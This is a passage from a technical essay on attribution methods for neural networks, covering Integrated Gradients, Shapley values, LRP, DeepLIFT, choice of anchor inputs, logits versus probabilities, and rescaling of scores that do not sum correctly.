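Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that Integrated Gradients was the only path method that treats interchangeable inputs alike. Others later found counterexamples. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn offer claims to replace the original.

For smooth functions, every attribution method that satisfies completeness, linearity, the null-player axiom and a sign condition is an average over paths on which no pixel moves back towards its anchor value. The sign condition is that no attribution may be negative if moving pixels from their anchor values towards their final values never lowers the output. Baseline Shapley averages over n! such paths, each changing one pixel at a time, while Integrated Gradients uses a single path. As with the Weber set, the attributions have the correct sum whichever of these paths a method uses.

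Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that any of several sets of further conditions narrows the choice to Integrated Gradients. One set requires the method to use a single path, give equal attributions to interchangeable pixels with equal values, and be unaffected by a change of units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Another includes proportionality, which requires the attributions to be proportional to the inputs when the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the anchor is zero. A third requires that an input with a steeper gradient everywhere never gets less attribution per unit of change than an input with a shallower one. The last fixes the split by exponents and requires the attributions for a smooth function to be the limit of those for its polynomial approximations.

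Proportionality is the easiest of these to test on an example. For (x + y)³ with x = 5 and y = 1, the output is 216. Integrated Gradients gives 180 and 36, in the ratio 5 to 1, while baseline Shapley gives 170 and 46. The Integrated Gradients split seems right if x and y are sums of money in the same fund. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that proportionality makes more sense for sharing costs than for explaining models, and they doubt that a single best method exists. So users can learn from their theorems which conditions they accept by choosing Integrated Gradients.

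*Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)* (Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen, 2026) connects baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients. The method puts the pixels in a random order, cuts the order into groups of m, and moves one group at a time from its anchor values to its final values, using Integrated Gradients within the group. It then averages the attributions over all orders. The result is baseline Shapley when each group has one pixel, and Integrated Gradients when a single group contains every pixel. Completeness holds for every group size, because each group's attributions sum to the change in output that the group causes, and these changes add up to the total change in output.

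In practice, Schut and colleagues sample some of the orders and replace each group's integral with the gradient at one random point. For ResNet-50, a common image classifier, one random order with eight groups took about 0.23 seconds, compared with 696 seconds for baseline Shapley. However, the attributions have the right total only on average over the random choices. For x²y treated as one group, a random point at stage α gives attributions that sum to 3α², which ranges from 0 to 3 and averages 1, the correct total.

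Schut and colleagues' method did well in a deletion test despite its inexact total. The test replaces pixels in order of attribution, highest first, and measures how quickly the class probability falls. Lower scores are better. On ResNet-50, the method scored 0.014 and Integrated Gradients scored 0.060 when the same all-zero image was both the anchor and the source of replacement pixels. The advantage depended on that match, since Integrated Gradients did better, with 0.080 against 0.183, when the anchor was black and the replacement pixels were white. A deletion test uses only the ranking of the pixels, so having the correct total doesn't improve the score.

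### Passing the output back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the output as the relevance of the output neuron. Let zᵢⱼ be the activation of neuron i times its weight into neuron j of the next layer, and let bⱼ be the bias of neuron j, a constant that the neuron adds to its inputs. In the common version that Ancona and colleagues analyse, neuron i receives

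Rᵢ = Σⱼ zᵢⱼ / (Σₖ zₖⱼ + bⱼ ± ε) × Rⱼ

The sum in the denominator runs over all the neurons that feed neuron j. The small number ε has the same sign as the rest of the denominator, so adding it keeps the denominator away from zero.

Consider one neuron with relevance 5, input terms 3 and 1, and a bias of 1. Ignoring ε, the denominator is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5. The inputs receive 3/5 and 1/5 of the relevance, which is 3 and 1. Only 4 of the 5 units reach the inputs, and the bias absorbs the rest. One can keep the full 5 by treating the bias differently:

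| Treatment of the bias | First input | Second input | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| It keeps its own share | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| The denominator leaves it out | 3.75 | 1.25 | 5 |
| The inputs divide it equally | 3.5 | 1.5 | 5 |

The last row follows Bach and colleagues' treatment of constants. The second and third rows both conserve relevance and differ only in the choice of which inputs get credit for a constant.

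The stabilising term ε also absorbs relevance. Suppose a neuron with relevance 1 and no bias has input terms 3 and −2.9, which sum to 0.1. Without ε, the inputs receive 30 and −29. Setting ε to 0.1 halves these to 15 and −14.5, but they now sum to 0.5 instead of 1. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), which recasts LRP as a two-player game, covers a family of rules that avoid such large numbers. These rules divide positive and negative terms separately, multiply the positive shares by α and the negative shares by β, and set α − β = 1 to conserve the total. With α = 2 and β = 1, the two inputs receive 2 and −1. But the rules conserve the total only if a neuron has terms of both signs. The neuron with terms 3 and 1 and a bias of 1 has no negative terms, so the formula would pass 8 units to its inputs from a relevance of 5.

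DeepLIFT also works backwards through the layers, but it divides changes instead of activations. It first runs the anchor input through the network and records every neuron's reference activation. The output neuron starts with f(x) − f(x′). Each neuron then passes its amount back to its inputs in proportion to how much their terms differ from their reference values:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ − zᵢⱼ′) / (Σₖ zₖⱼ − Σₖ zₖⱼ′) × Rⱼ

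DeepLIFT divides up the change in output between the anchor and the input. The biases are the same in both runs, so they cancel. Suppose the output neuron has terms 3 and 1 and a bias of 1, which gives an output of 5. If both terms are 0 for the anchor, the anchor value is 1. DeepLIFT divides the change of 4 into 3 and 1, and adding the anchor value gives the full output of 5.

In deeper networks, the relevance that biases absorb doesn't always equal the anchor value. Ancona and colleagues prove that the LRP rule above equals gradient × input when every non-linear unit is a ReLU. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the rule therefore gives the input an attribution of 0, and the constant 1 in front absorbs the whole output, although the anchor value is 0. DeepLIFT reaches the total here because it uses the ReLU's average slope. As x rises from 0 to 2, the ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 and its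 output from 1 to 0, so the average slope is ½ and x gets an attribution of 1.

Because DeepLIFT uses one average slope per unit, it is faster than Integrated Gradients and, according to Ancona and colleagues, usually approximates it well. The approximation fails when a network multiplies two activations. Their example is ReLU(x − 1) × ReLU(y), with an anchor of zero. At x = 2 and y = 1 the output is 1, but their formulation of DeepLIFT attributes 1 to each input, so the attributions sum to 2. Those from Integrated Gradients still sum to 1.

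### Counting the biases

Another way to deal with biases is to list them openly. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, start with ReLU networks that have no biases. Multiplying the input of such a network by a positive number k multiplies its output by k, so f(kx) = k × f(x). Differentiating both sides with respect to k and setting k to 1 gives

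f(x) = Σ xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

For these networks, gradient × input is complete without an anchor. If a network has biases, one can treat them as extra inputs and repeat the argument:

f(x) = Σ xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σ bⱼ × ∂f/∂bⱼ

Srinivas and Fleuret call the gradients for the inputs, together with the terms for the biases, the full gradient. For the neuron above, the equation is 5 = (3 + 1) + 1. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the outer bias gets 1, and the inner bias and the input get 0. The terms add up to the output, but part of the total belongs to the network's parameters and not to pixels. That part can be large because many networks normalise activations with averages saved from training, which act as biases. Srinivas and Fleuret observed that these implicit biases are often much larger than the explicit ones.

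In a convolutional network, each bias acts at every position in the image, so its terms form a map. Srinivas and Fleuret take absolute values, rescale each map to run from 0 to 1 and add the maps into a single picture, FullGrad, which no longer sums to the output.

Srinivas and Fleuret turned to biases because of a theorem about pixel maps. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, which means that its inputs fall into regions, and within each region the network is a linear function with fixed weights and one constant. A map is weakly dependent on the input if it stays the same throughout each region. The gradient is weakly dependent because it consists of the region's weights. They prove that no map with one number per pixel can in general be both weakly dependent and complete.

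For attributions that add up, the reason is simple. The output changes as the image moves within a region, so a fixed set of numbers can't keep summing to it. But Srinivas and Fleuret use a broader notion of completeness, which allows any formula that recovers the output from the map and the image. Their argument is a matter of counting. A linear function of D pixels has D weights and a constant, and a map has room for only D numbers. (A contrived code could pack D + 1 real numbers into D, but not if the map has to vary continuously with the weights.)

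Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate the conflict with a function of two inputs that equals x + 3y when neither input exceeds 1 and 3x + y when both do. With zero as the anchor, Integrated Gradients gives these results:

| Input (x, y) | Output | Attribution of x | Attribution of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 6 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| (2, 2) | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| (4, 4) | 16 | 10 | 6 |

All three points are in the region where the output is three times as sensitive to x as to y, yet the ranking changes from one point to the next. Srinivas and Fleuret find this counter-intuitive. Their function jumps to 0 when only one input exceeds 1, which a ReLU network can't do, but the network x + 3y + 2ReLU(x − 1) − 2ReLU(y − 1) matches it in both regions without the jump. This network is the sum of a function of x and a function of y. At (1.5, 1.5), the first is 2.5 and the second is 3.5, so any method that satisfies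 completeness, linearity and the null-player axiom must give these same numbers, including baseline Shapley. The attributions are correct as an account of how much each input contributed to the output of 6, and are misleading only to someone who wants to know which input would change the output most from that point.

### Vision transformers

Much recent work on conservation concerns vision transformers. These networks cut an image into patches and repeatedly replace each patch's internal representation with a weighted mixture of all the patches' representations, a step called attention. The weights depend on the image. Between these steps, layer normalisation shifts and rescales each representation so that its numbers have a fixed mean and spread. *Playing the Network Backward* identifies both operations as reasons LRP stops conserving relevance.

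The scaling argument for bias-free networks shows why gradient × input attributions can fail to sum to the output when a network uses normalisation or attention. Normalising the numbers 3 and 1 gives 1 and −1, and so does normalising 6 and 2. Since doubling the inputs leaves the output unchanged, the same differentiation gives Σ xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ = 0, so the attributions sum to zero whatever the output is. Attention multiplies weights by representations, and both depend on the image. If a function is the product of two such quantities and each doubles when the input doubles, the attributions sum to twice the output.

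A common remedy is to treat the attention weights and the normalisation statistics as constants. In the example, if we hold the spread at 1, the first output is half the difference between the two inputs, so their terms are 1.5 and −0.5, which sum to the output of 1. If we also hold the mean at 2, it acts as a bias of −2, and the first input's term becomes 3. With the attention weights fixed, a patch gets no credit for directing the network's attention to another patch, even if that is the main reason it matters.

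*HiLRP* (2026) found that 0.82 of the relevance survived when attention weights were held fixed. Only 0.29 survived under AttnLRP, a rival rule that also sends relevance through the attention weights, using a linear approximation. On one standard transformer, however, AttnLRP was better at locating the object in the image. *HiLRP* keeps the fixed-weight rule as its default, on the ground that AttnLRP's sharper map no longer decomposes the logit. *Playing the Network Backward* found the opposite for location on a transformer of the same type, with a score of 0.711 for fixed attention weights and 0.624 when ordinary gradients passed through the attention step. The two papers compare different rules, so their results don't contradict each other, but they give no reason to expect a map with a better total to be better or worse at locating objects.

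Other proposals add routes that earlier rules left out. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review, describes a method by Chefer, Gur and Wolf that aims to preserve the total through attention and through skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) notes that AttnLRP doesn't pass relevance through a transformer's position codes, which mark where each patch was in the image. In the paper's visual comparison, maps made only from the relevance of these codes were about as good as AttnLRP's, and they covered whole objects where AttnLRP's picked out a few patches. Like a bias, a position code isn't part of any pixel's colour, but it belongs to one patch, so that patch is a natural place to put its share.

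### Checking the sum

Computers approximate the integral in Integrated Gradients with a limited number of steps, so the attributions may not add up exactly to the required total. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore recommend checking the total and adding steps if the gap is too large. They found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5 per cent of the required value, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model.

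For the four-patch network, the attributions at stage α sum to 2 + 18α². Taking the gradient at the end of each step, as in Sundararajan and colleagues' formula, gives these totals instead of 8:

| Steps | Sum of attributions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20 |
| 10 | 8.93 |
| 20 | 8.46 |
| 100 | 8.09 |

With one step, the method is gradient × input. Taking the gradient at the midpoint of each step instead gives 7.985 with only ten steps, so a large gap can be due to crude numerical integration.

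The check can also expose random outputs. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) computes Shapley values for parts of a prompt to a large language model whose output is partly random. The scores for intermediate subsets cancel in the sum only if each subset has the same score every time it occurs. If a subset scores 3 when the formula adds it and 3.4 when the formula subtracts it, the difference stays in the sum. *llmSHAP* restores the total by storing the first score for each subset and reusing it. The sum is then exact for the stored scores, but another run could produce different scores and different attributions that also add up.

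A correct sum is weak evidence that the individual attributions are right, because errors of opposite sign cancel and any gap can be removed by spreading it evenly over the image. Checking the sum also can't detect attributions that depend on how a programmer wrote the network. Sundararajan and Najmi discuss a variant of SHAP that applies the Shapley value one layer at a time. If the four-patch network first multiplies A by B and then multiplies the result by C, the variant gives half of the 6 to C and a quarter each to A and B, so the attributions are 3.5, 1.5, 3 and 0. If the network multiplies B by C first, the attributions are 5, 1.5, 1.5 and 0. Both sets sum to 8, and the two networks give the same output for every image.

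DeepLIFT has the same weakness. Sundararajan and colleagues compare ReLU(ReLU(x) − 1 − ReLU(y)) with ReLU(ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(y)), which are equal for all x and y. At x = 3 and y = 1, with an anchor of zero, DeepLIFT gives 1.5 and −0.5 for the first version and 2 and −1 for the second. Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both, because it uses only the gradients of the whole function. The difference may not matter to a developer who wants to follow the computation inside one network. But for anyone who wants to know how the output depends on the pixels, at least one of DeepLIFT's results must be wrong, even though both pass the check with a gap of zero.

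## Choosing the anchor value

Checking the sum works equally well for any anchor input, so it can't show whether the chosen one is sensible. But the anchor value determines how much of the output is attributed to the pixels in total, and the anchor input affects how that total is divided among them.

The four-patch example has so far used a blank anchor. Suppose the anchor is instead an image in which patch A is already present. The network outputs 3 for this image, which leaves 6 of the final 9 to share. Patch A is the same in both images and gets nothing, while B and C split the 6. Other anchors give other results:

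| Patches present in the anchor | Anchor value | Shapley values of A, B, C, D | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4, 2, 2, 0 | 8 |
| A | 3 | 0, 3, 3, 0 | 6 |
| A and B | 3 | 0, 0, 6, 0 | 6 |
| B and C | 1 | 8, 0, 0, 0 | 8 |

In every row, the anchor value and the attributions add up to 9. Patch A has the largest share in the first row and none in the second, although the network and the explained image are the same. The anchors in the first and last rows have the same output but lead to different shares.

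### Black, blurred and random anchors

Integrated Gradients scales each pixel's attribution by its change from the anchor, so a black anchor gives every black pixel an attribution of zero. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, show this in Inception V4, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Their map for "killer whale" leaves out the black parts of the whale. Any anchor of a single colour has the same problem with pixels of that colour.

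An anchor of zero, which makes every pixel black, is reasonable if black means nothing is there, but part of the whale is also black. Sturmfels and colleagues give a medical example in which a model predicts a patient's risk from measurements that include blood sugar. With an anchor of zero, a blood sugar of zero would get no attribution, even though it would be fatal.

One possible anchor moves every pixel to the permitted value farthest from its own, so every pixel changes. But this anchor contains a lot of information about the original image, so it doesn't represent the image's absence. A blurred copy of the image is closer to what people mean by missing information. However, a pixel that resembles its neighbours hardly changes under blurring, so the method favours edges and fine texture. Random noise doesn't favour edges or texture, but some image pixels will happen to be close to their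 random replacements and will get almost no attribution.

Averaging the attributions over many random anchors makes them depend less on any one anchor. The anchors can also be real images from the training data, a method called expected gradients. A black pixel then gets its attribution from comparisons with images that are not black at that point. The anchor value plus the attributions still equals the network's output, but the sum takes more samples to converge.

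Averaging the outputs over many anchors can give a different anchor value from using the output of one average image. Suppose half the images in a collection are blank and half are full. The average output is (1 + 9)/2 = 5. In the average image every patch is at half strength, and if the formula holds for dimmed patches, the output is 1 + 1 + 0.75 = 2.75. *Canonical Integrated Gradients* (Hentschel, 2026) gives a similar example in which the output for the average input is 1 but the average output is 2.

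To compare the anchors, Sturmfels and colleagues ran a deletion test on 1,000 correctly classified images. They replaced the highest-ranked pixels with average or blurred values and recorded how fast the logit fell. Uniform noise and training images did better than most other anchors. The blurred anchor did equally well when the test also used blurring. A similar match helped Schut and colleagues' method. In another test, Sturmfels and colleagues removed a box around the centre of each map. All the anchors scored about the same, only slightly better than a random map, possibly because the object is usually in the middle of the photograph. Sturmfels and colleagues don't name a best anchor.

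An attribution map can look right without showing what the network relied on. In one altered set of handwritten digits, the brightness of the top left corner encoded the digit, and a network learned to rely on that corner. An edge detector produced neat outlines of the digits, which look like a good explanation, but expected gradients correctly highlighted the corner.

### Three value functions

A Shapley value also requires an output for images in which only some pixels are present. Sundararajan and Najmi distinguish three ways to define it, each of which implies an anchor value:

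- Fixed reference: the absent pixels take their values from one anchor image x′. The anchor value is f(x′).
- Independent draws: the absent pixels take their values from an image drawn at random from a collection, whatever the present pixels look like. The value is the average output over such draws, and the anchor value is the average output over the collection.
- Conditional draws: the value is the average output over only those images that match the explained image on the present pixels, E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. With no pixels present there is nothing to match, so the anchor value is again the average output over the collection.

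Merrick and Taly point out that SHAP's formal definition uses conditional draws, but KernelSHAP, a sampling method from the same paper, uses independent ones. QII draws each absent pixel separately from that pixel's own range of values. Sundararajan and Najmi show that separate draws change the anchor value. If two inputs are always equal, and are 0 or 1 with equal probability, their product averages 0.5. Drawing them separately lowers the average to 0.25.

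For the collection of blank and full images, the four approaches give these results:

| Source of the absent patches | Anchor value | A, B, C, D | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A blank image | 1 | 4, 2, 2, 0 | 8 |
| A random image from the collection | 5 | 2, 1, 1, 0 | 4 |
| A separate draw for each patch | 2.75 | 2.75, 1.75, 1.75, 0 | 6.25 |
| Images that match the present patches | 5 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 |

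In the last row, D gets as much attribution as A, although D has no effect on the network's output. Every image in the collection that contains D is a full image, so knowing that D is present raises the expected output from 5 to 9. Sundararajan and Najmi describe the general case, in which no other image in the data shares any value with the explained one. A single known pixel then identifies the image, so all pixels get equal attributions whatever the network computes.

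Photographs seldom match exactly on more than a few pixels, so conditional draws need either a tolerance for near matches or a model that fills in the missing pixels plausibly. The attributions then also depend on that tolerance or model. Independent and conditional draws agree when the pixels are statistically independent, but neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly related. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* defends independent draws on causal grounds.

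### Images unlike the training data

Baseline Shapley mixes a photograph with black, and independent draws paste parts of one photograph into another. Both produce unrealistic images, and Sturmfels and colleagues note that the faded images of Integrated Gradients are also outside the training distribution. Training gives little reason to expect a sensible output for any of these images.

Checking the sum can't reveal the problem, because the outputs for partly masked images cancel when the attributions are added. Suppose the network responds to the edges of a black square covering C as it would to C itself. With A and B present and C blacked out, it then outputs 9 instead of 3. The Shapley values become 5, 3, 0 and 0, which still sum to 8, but C has lost its whole share because of how the network responds to the black square.

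Tests that delete pixels have the same weakness. The output may fall because important pixels are gone or because the altered image is unlike the training images. One remedy is to delete the pixels from the training images too and train a new network, but Sturmfels and colleagues describe how this can mislead. If the original network uses only one of two closely related features, an attribution to that feature is correct, yet the new network could use the other and lose no accuracy.

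Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, tried to measure how well masking removes information. Good masking should remove the interactions that involve the masked patches, as measured by Harsanyi dividends from game theory, without creating new ones, such as a false edge. They cut 20 handwritten digits and 20 small colour photographs into 8 by 8 grids of patches and masked patches at random. Their score, where lower is better, is the total strength of the interactions in the masked images, minus the strength found in white noise, as a fraction of the strength in the original.

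| Masked cells replaced with | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Average values | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| A blurred copy | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Conditional draws | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Anchor learned by Ren and colleagues | 0.22 | 0.12 |

Average values did best among the usual choices on digits and worst on photographs, so a good anchor for one dataset may be a poor one for another. The method in the last row learns its anchor by reducing interactions among small groups of patches, which is close to what the score measures, so its result is less impressive. With only 40 images, small differences between the other rows mean little.

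### Logits or probabilities

The total also depends on which output is decomposed. Suppose the four-patch network computes the logit for "cat", and "dog", the only other class, has a constant logit of 3. The probability of "cat" is 0.12 for the blank image, 0.50 with only patch A present and almost 1 for the full image. The attributions sum to 0.88 for the probability and 8 for the logit. Patch A gets 62 per cent of the probability total but half of the logit total, because going from A alone to the full image adds 6 to the logit but only 0.50 to the probability, not much more than the 0.38 that A adds by itself.

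Experiments don't settle whether logits or probabilities are the better output to use. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) tests methods on networks with a planted trigger, so the decisive pixels are known. Methods that integrate gradients did better with logits, and class activation maps, which build a heatmap from a late layer of the network, did better with probabilities. Results for simpler gradient methods fluctuated.

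*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) describes a more basic problem with using a single logit. The softmax function depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same function of the image to every class's logit changes the gradients of each logit but none of the probabilities. In the example, adding 4D to both the "cat" and "dog" logits leaves the probabilities for all sixteen images the same. But the "cat" logit for the full image rises to 13, the attributions sum to 12, and D's attribution rises from 0 to 4. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that logits are meaningless on their own.

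In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) modified VGG19, a widely used image classifier, by adding to every logit ten times the summed activations at the top left position of a late layer. They made heatmaps with Grad-CAM, a gradient-based class activation method. For images of a football, a maze and a dog, the change made the logit maps highlight the top left corner but left the probability maps the same. Lerma and Lucas warn that someone could tamper with a published network in this way without altering its predictions. Further training wouldn't repair it, because the training loss doesn't depend on the added term. They show only a few images, but adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged for any image.

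*Beyond Softmax* (2025) describes a related fault in class activation maps. Shifting all classes' weights for one feature by the same constant changes the map but not the probabilities. Adding a constant brightens the map wherever that feature is active, and subtracting one can turn a positive weight negative and make the region vanish.

Ordinary training can also produce such common terms. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) found that changing an image's brightness shifted the logits of a network trained to resist adversarial changes. The softmax cancels any shift common to all logits, so the training objective doesn't require one. Part of a "cat" logit's attributions may therefore reflect brightness and be irrelevant to whether the network scores "cat" above "dog".

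Decomposing a quantity from which the common term cancels avoids the problem. Probabilities, their logarithms and the difference between two logits all work. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) uses log-probabilities. Hentschel subtracts the average of all the logits from each one, arguing that probabilities saturate. With two classes, the centred "cat" logit is half the difference between "cat" and "dog". Its anchor value is −1, and the attributions are 2, 1, 1 and 0 with or without the added 4D. All these quantities depend on the other classes, which suits someone who wants to know why the network predicted "cat".

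### Three principles for choosing an anchor

Completeness holds for any anchor, so choosing one requires another criterion. Merrick and Taly take theirs from psychology. Since people explain surprising outcomes by contrasting them with normal ones, the person who wants the explanation should first choose the contrast. If grading software gives an essay a B+, the relevant references are the essays that got an A− rather than all essays.

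Their loan example shows how much the choice of anchor can change the attributions. A model that predicts defaults gave a rejected applicant a score of 0.28. When the applicant was compared with all applications, whose scores averaged 0.14, credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each had an attribution of about zero. When the comparison was with accepted applications, which averaged 0.05, these attributions rose to 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03, although the number of recently opened accounts remained the largest factor at 0.11. Each set of attributions plus its anchor equals the applicant's score, but only the second set shows how the applicant differs specifically from people who got loans.

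The approach assumes that the user has a definite question and can find a relevant group. Even then, the average over the group may hide large differences between references. Merrick and Taly prove that, under independent draws, the attributions for a group of references are the averages of the attributions for each reference alone. In a model of bicycle rentals, the hour of the day had an average attribution of only 3 for a prediction of 210 rentals, because positive and negative values mostly cancelled. It had the largest attribution, ignoring sign, in more than 60 per cent of the comparisons with a single reference. Merrick and Taly recommend looking at the spread of the attributions before relying on the mean.

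Ren and colleagues look for an anchor in the network rather than in the user's question. Citing Occam's razor, they hold that a feature is truly absent when it triggers the fewest interactions. Their example is f = w(p − 2)(q − 3), which outputs w at p = 3 and q = 4. With 2 and 3 as the anchor, there is one interaction and each input gets w/2. With 1 and 1 as the anchor, the function splits into a constant of 2w, two single-input terms and an interaction, and the attributions are −w and 0. Ren and colleagues call these attributions incorrect. But adding them to the anchor's output also gives w (2w − w + 0), so the judgement rests entirely on their preference for simplicity.

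Which anchor leaves the fewest terms depends on which images are counted. For the full four-patch image, an anchor with A present leaves one interaction, BC, while the blank anchor leaves two terms, A and ABC. Using the image itself as the anchor would leave no terms, since there would be nothing to explain. Ren and colleagues avoid this by adding up the count over many images. Over all sixteen images, the blank anchor has fewer terms, 10 against 14 for the anchor with A present. Even so, an anchor that gives a simple description need not correspond to anything people would recognise as absence.

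Hentschel returns to the user's question but proposes a default, which is to ask why the network predicts this output instead of the one it would give without any information about the case. For a classifier, this neutral prediction is the overall frequency of each class. Many different images may produce it, so Hentschel averages Integrated Gradients over real images. Images whose outputs are close to neutral get more weight, and the weights are adjusted until the average output is exactly neutral.

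Any set of references with a neutral average gives the same total, but the shares can differ. Suppose the neutral output in the four-patch example is 1. The blank image and the image with only B and C both produce this output. The blank image gives shares of 4, 2, 2 and 0, and the other gives 8, 0, 0 and 0. If the two images are equally common, the average shares are 6, 1, 1 and 0. Hentschel's method therefore depends on the data for both the class frequencies and the mix of neutral images. Hentschel also accepts that other questions need other references, and gives the same example of accepted loan applications. The neutral anchor is thus one more contrast, and it suits users who have no particular comparison group in mind.

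Hentschel compared four anchors: black, the average image, expected gradients and neutral references. The comparison used 540 test images of handwritten digits, 8 by 8 pixels each, and a network that was 98.1 per cent accurate. The neutral references had an effective size of about 341 out of 1,257 training images. A network this accurate is confident about most digits, which suggests that many of these references are neutral only when averaged together. Hentschel then averaged the size of each pixel's attributions over all the test images. The averages for the other three anchors correlated with one another at about 0.99, but those for the black anchor correlated with them at only 0.75 to 0.77.

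For individual images, the black anchor typically shared only two or three of its five highest-scoring pixels with the neutral references. The average image and expected gradients shared about four, but they agreed with the neutral references on the most important pixel in only 59 and 55 per cent of images, respectively. Switching between realistic anchors therefore made little difference to averages over the whole test set, but often changed which pixel ranked highest for a particular digit.

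## Rescaling scores that do not add up

Many widely used methods return scores that don't add up to the required total for any standard anchor. To compare such scores with complete attributions, researchers usually rescale them first. They can multiply every score by the same factor, add the same amount to every score, or choose the factor that makes the scaled scores best predict how the output changes when they remove pixels. The choice of rescaling can even change which pixels count for a class and which count against it.

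### Scores in different units

A gradient is a rate, so its size depends on the units of the pixels. If a program stores brightness on a scale from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, each gradient becomes 255 times smaller, even though the network gives the same output for the same picture. Multiplying each gradient by the pixel's change from its anchor removes this dependence, because the change becomes 255 times larger. In *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) call plain gradients local scores and the products global scores, and recommend comparing scores only with others of the same kind.

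Captum, a software library of attribution methods, makes the same distinction when it tests scores. It lists plain gradients, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation (a gradient method that discards negative signals on the way back through the network) as methods whose scores leave out the pixel values. The test multiplies each of these scores by the amount the pixel moves. If a score already includes the full change from the anchor, the test multiplies it by the fraction of that change the pixel moves, so a pixel moved halfway to its anchor contributes half its score.

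Scores in the right units can still have the wrong total. Attributions for the four-patch network must sum to 8, but its occlusion scores sum to 20 because occlusion assigns the whole interaction to each of A, B and C. Its Banzhaf values sum to 6.5.

Class activation maps have the least meaningful totals. Grad-CAM weights each channel of a late layer's activations by its average gradient, sums the channels at each position and sets negative sums to zero. A typical map has 7 by 7 cells. Enlarging it to 224 by 224 pixels turns each cell into 1,024 pixels, so the total grows by a factor of about 1,024. Programs often also divide the map by its largest value for display, after which the total has no connection to the logit.

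### Multiplying every score by the same factor

Let a₁ to aₙ be the raw scores and T the required total, which is the network output minus the anchor value. The simplest normalisation factor is

c = T / (a₁ + … + aₙ)

For the occlusion scores, c is 8/20 = 0.4, and the rescaled scores are 3.2, 2.4, 2.4 and 0. For the Banzhaf values, c is 8/6.5, or about 1.23, and the rescaled values are about 4.31, 1.85, 1.85 and 0.

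Economists call this rule proportional surplus sharing. If several workers earn more together than they would in total by working alone, the rule gives each worker what they would earn alone plus a share of the surplus proportional to that amount. This multiplies everyone's solo earnings by the same factor. Game theorists call the rescaled Banzhaf values the normalised Banzhaf value. Van der Laan and van den Brink (1998), in *Axiomatizations of the normalized Banzhaf value and the Shapley value*, point out that it doesn't satisfy some of the axioms behind the Banzhaf value. They give new axioms that characterise it, along with similar ones for the Shapley value. One can therefore justify the rescaled values with the new axioms, but not with those for the raw values.

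Rescaling destroys linearity. The four-patch network is the sum of two terms, 2A and 6ABC, which can be rescaled separately. For 2A, the Banzhaf values are 2, 0, 0 and 0, which already have the right sum. For 6ABC, they are 1.5 each for A, B and C, and a factor of 4/3 raises them to 2. Adding the results gives the Shapley values, 4, 2, 2 and 0, whereas rescaling the values for the whole network gives 4.31, 1.85, 1.85 and 0. Rescaling each term separately also turns occlusion scores into Shapley values, but the factors are 1 for 2A and ⅓ for 6ABC, so no single factor for the whole network can do the same.

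Rescaling can reduce an input's score below the amount clearly due to that input alone. In the study-room network of Deng and colleagues, 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book, the occlusion scores for the book, desk and lamp are 5, 2 and 2. They sum to 9 instead of 5, so each is multiplied by 5/9. The book's score drops to 2.78, which is less than the 3 it adds without the other objects.

Rescaling by a positive factor doesn't change how the patches within one image rank by score. Comparisons between images are less reliable, because each image has its own factor. If only patch A is present, blanking it lowers the output by 2, which is also the required total, so the factor is 1 and A keeps its score of 2. In the full image, blanking A lowers the output by 8, which is rescaled to 3.2. Blanking A therefore has four times as much effect in the full image, but A's rescaled score is only 1.6 times as large.

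The factor also depends on an anchor value, even if the method never used an anchor. The gradients for the full image are 8, 6, 6 and 0. If patch A is already present in the anchor, the required total is 6 and the factor is 0.3, so the rescaled gradients are 2.4, 1.8, 1.8 and 0. Patch A has the largest score, although Integrated Gradients would give it a score of 0 because it is the same in the anchor and the image.

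Negative scores cause a worse problem, because rescaling can reverse every sign. Consider a network with two patches, X and Y, and the output 6X − Y − 3XY, which is 0 for the blank image and 2 for the full one. Blanking X lowers the output to −1, and blanking Y raises it to 6, so the occlusion scores are 3 and −4. These sum to −1, so reaching the required total of 2 means multiplying them by −2. The rescaled scores, −6 and 8, have the correct total but the wrong signs.

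The factor also grows without limit as the sum of the raw scores approaches zero. Scores of 3 and −2.99 sum to 0.01, so a required total of 2 means multiplying them by 200, which gives 600 and −598. If the scores sum to zero, no factor can produce a total other than zero. Dividing the scores by the sum of their absolute values avoids these problems, but the results generally do not add up to the required total.

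### Adding the same amount to every score

The second repair divides the gap equally among the n scores:

new score = aᵢ + (T − a₁ − … − aₙ)/n

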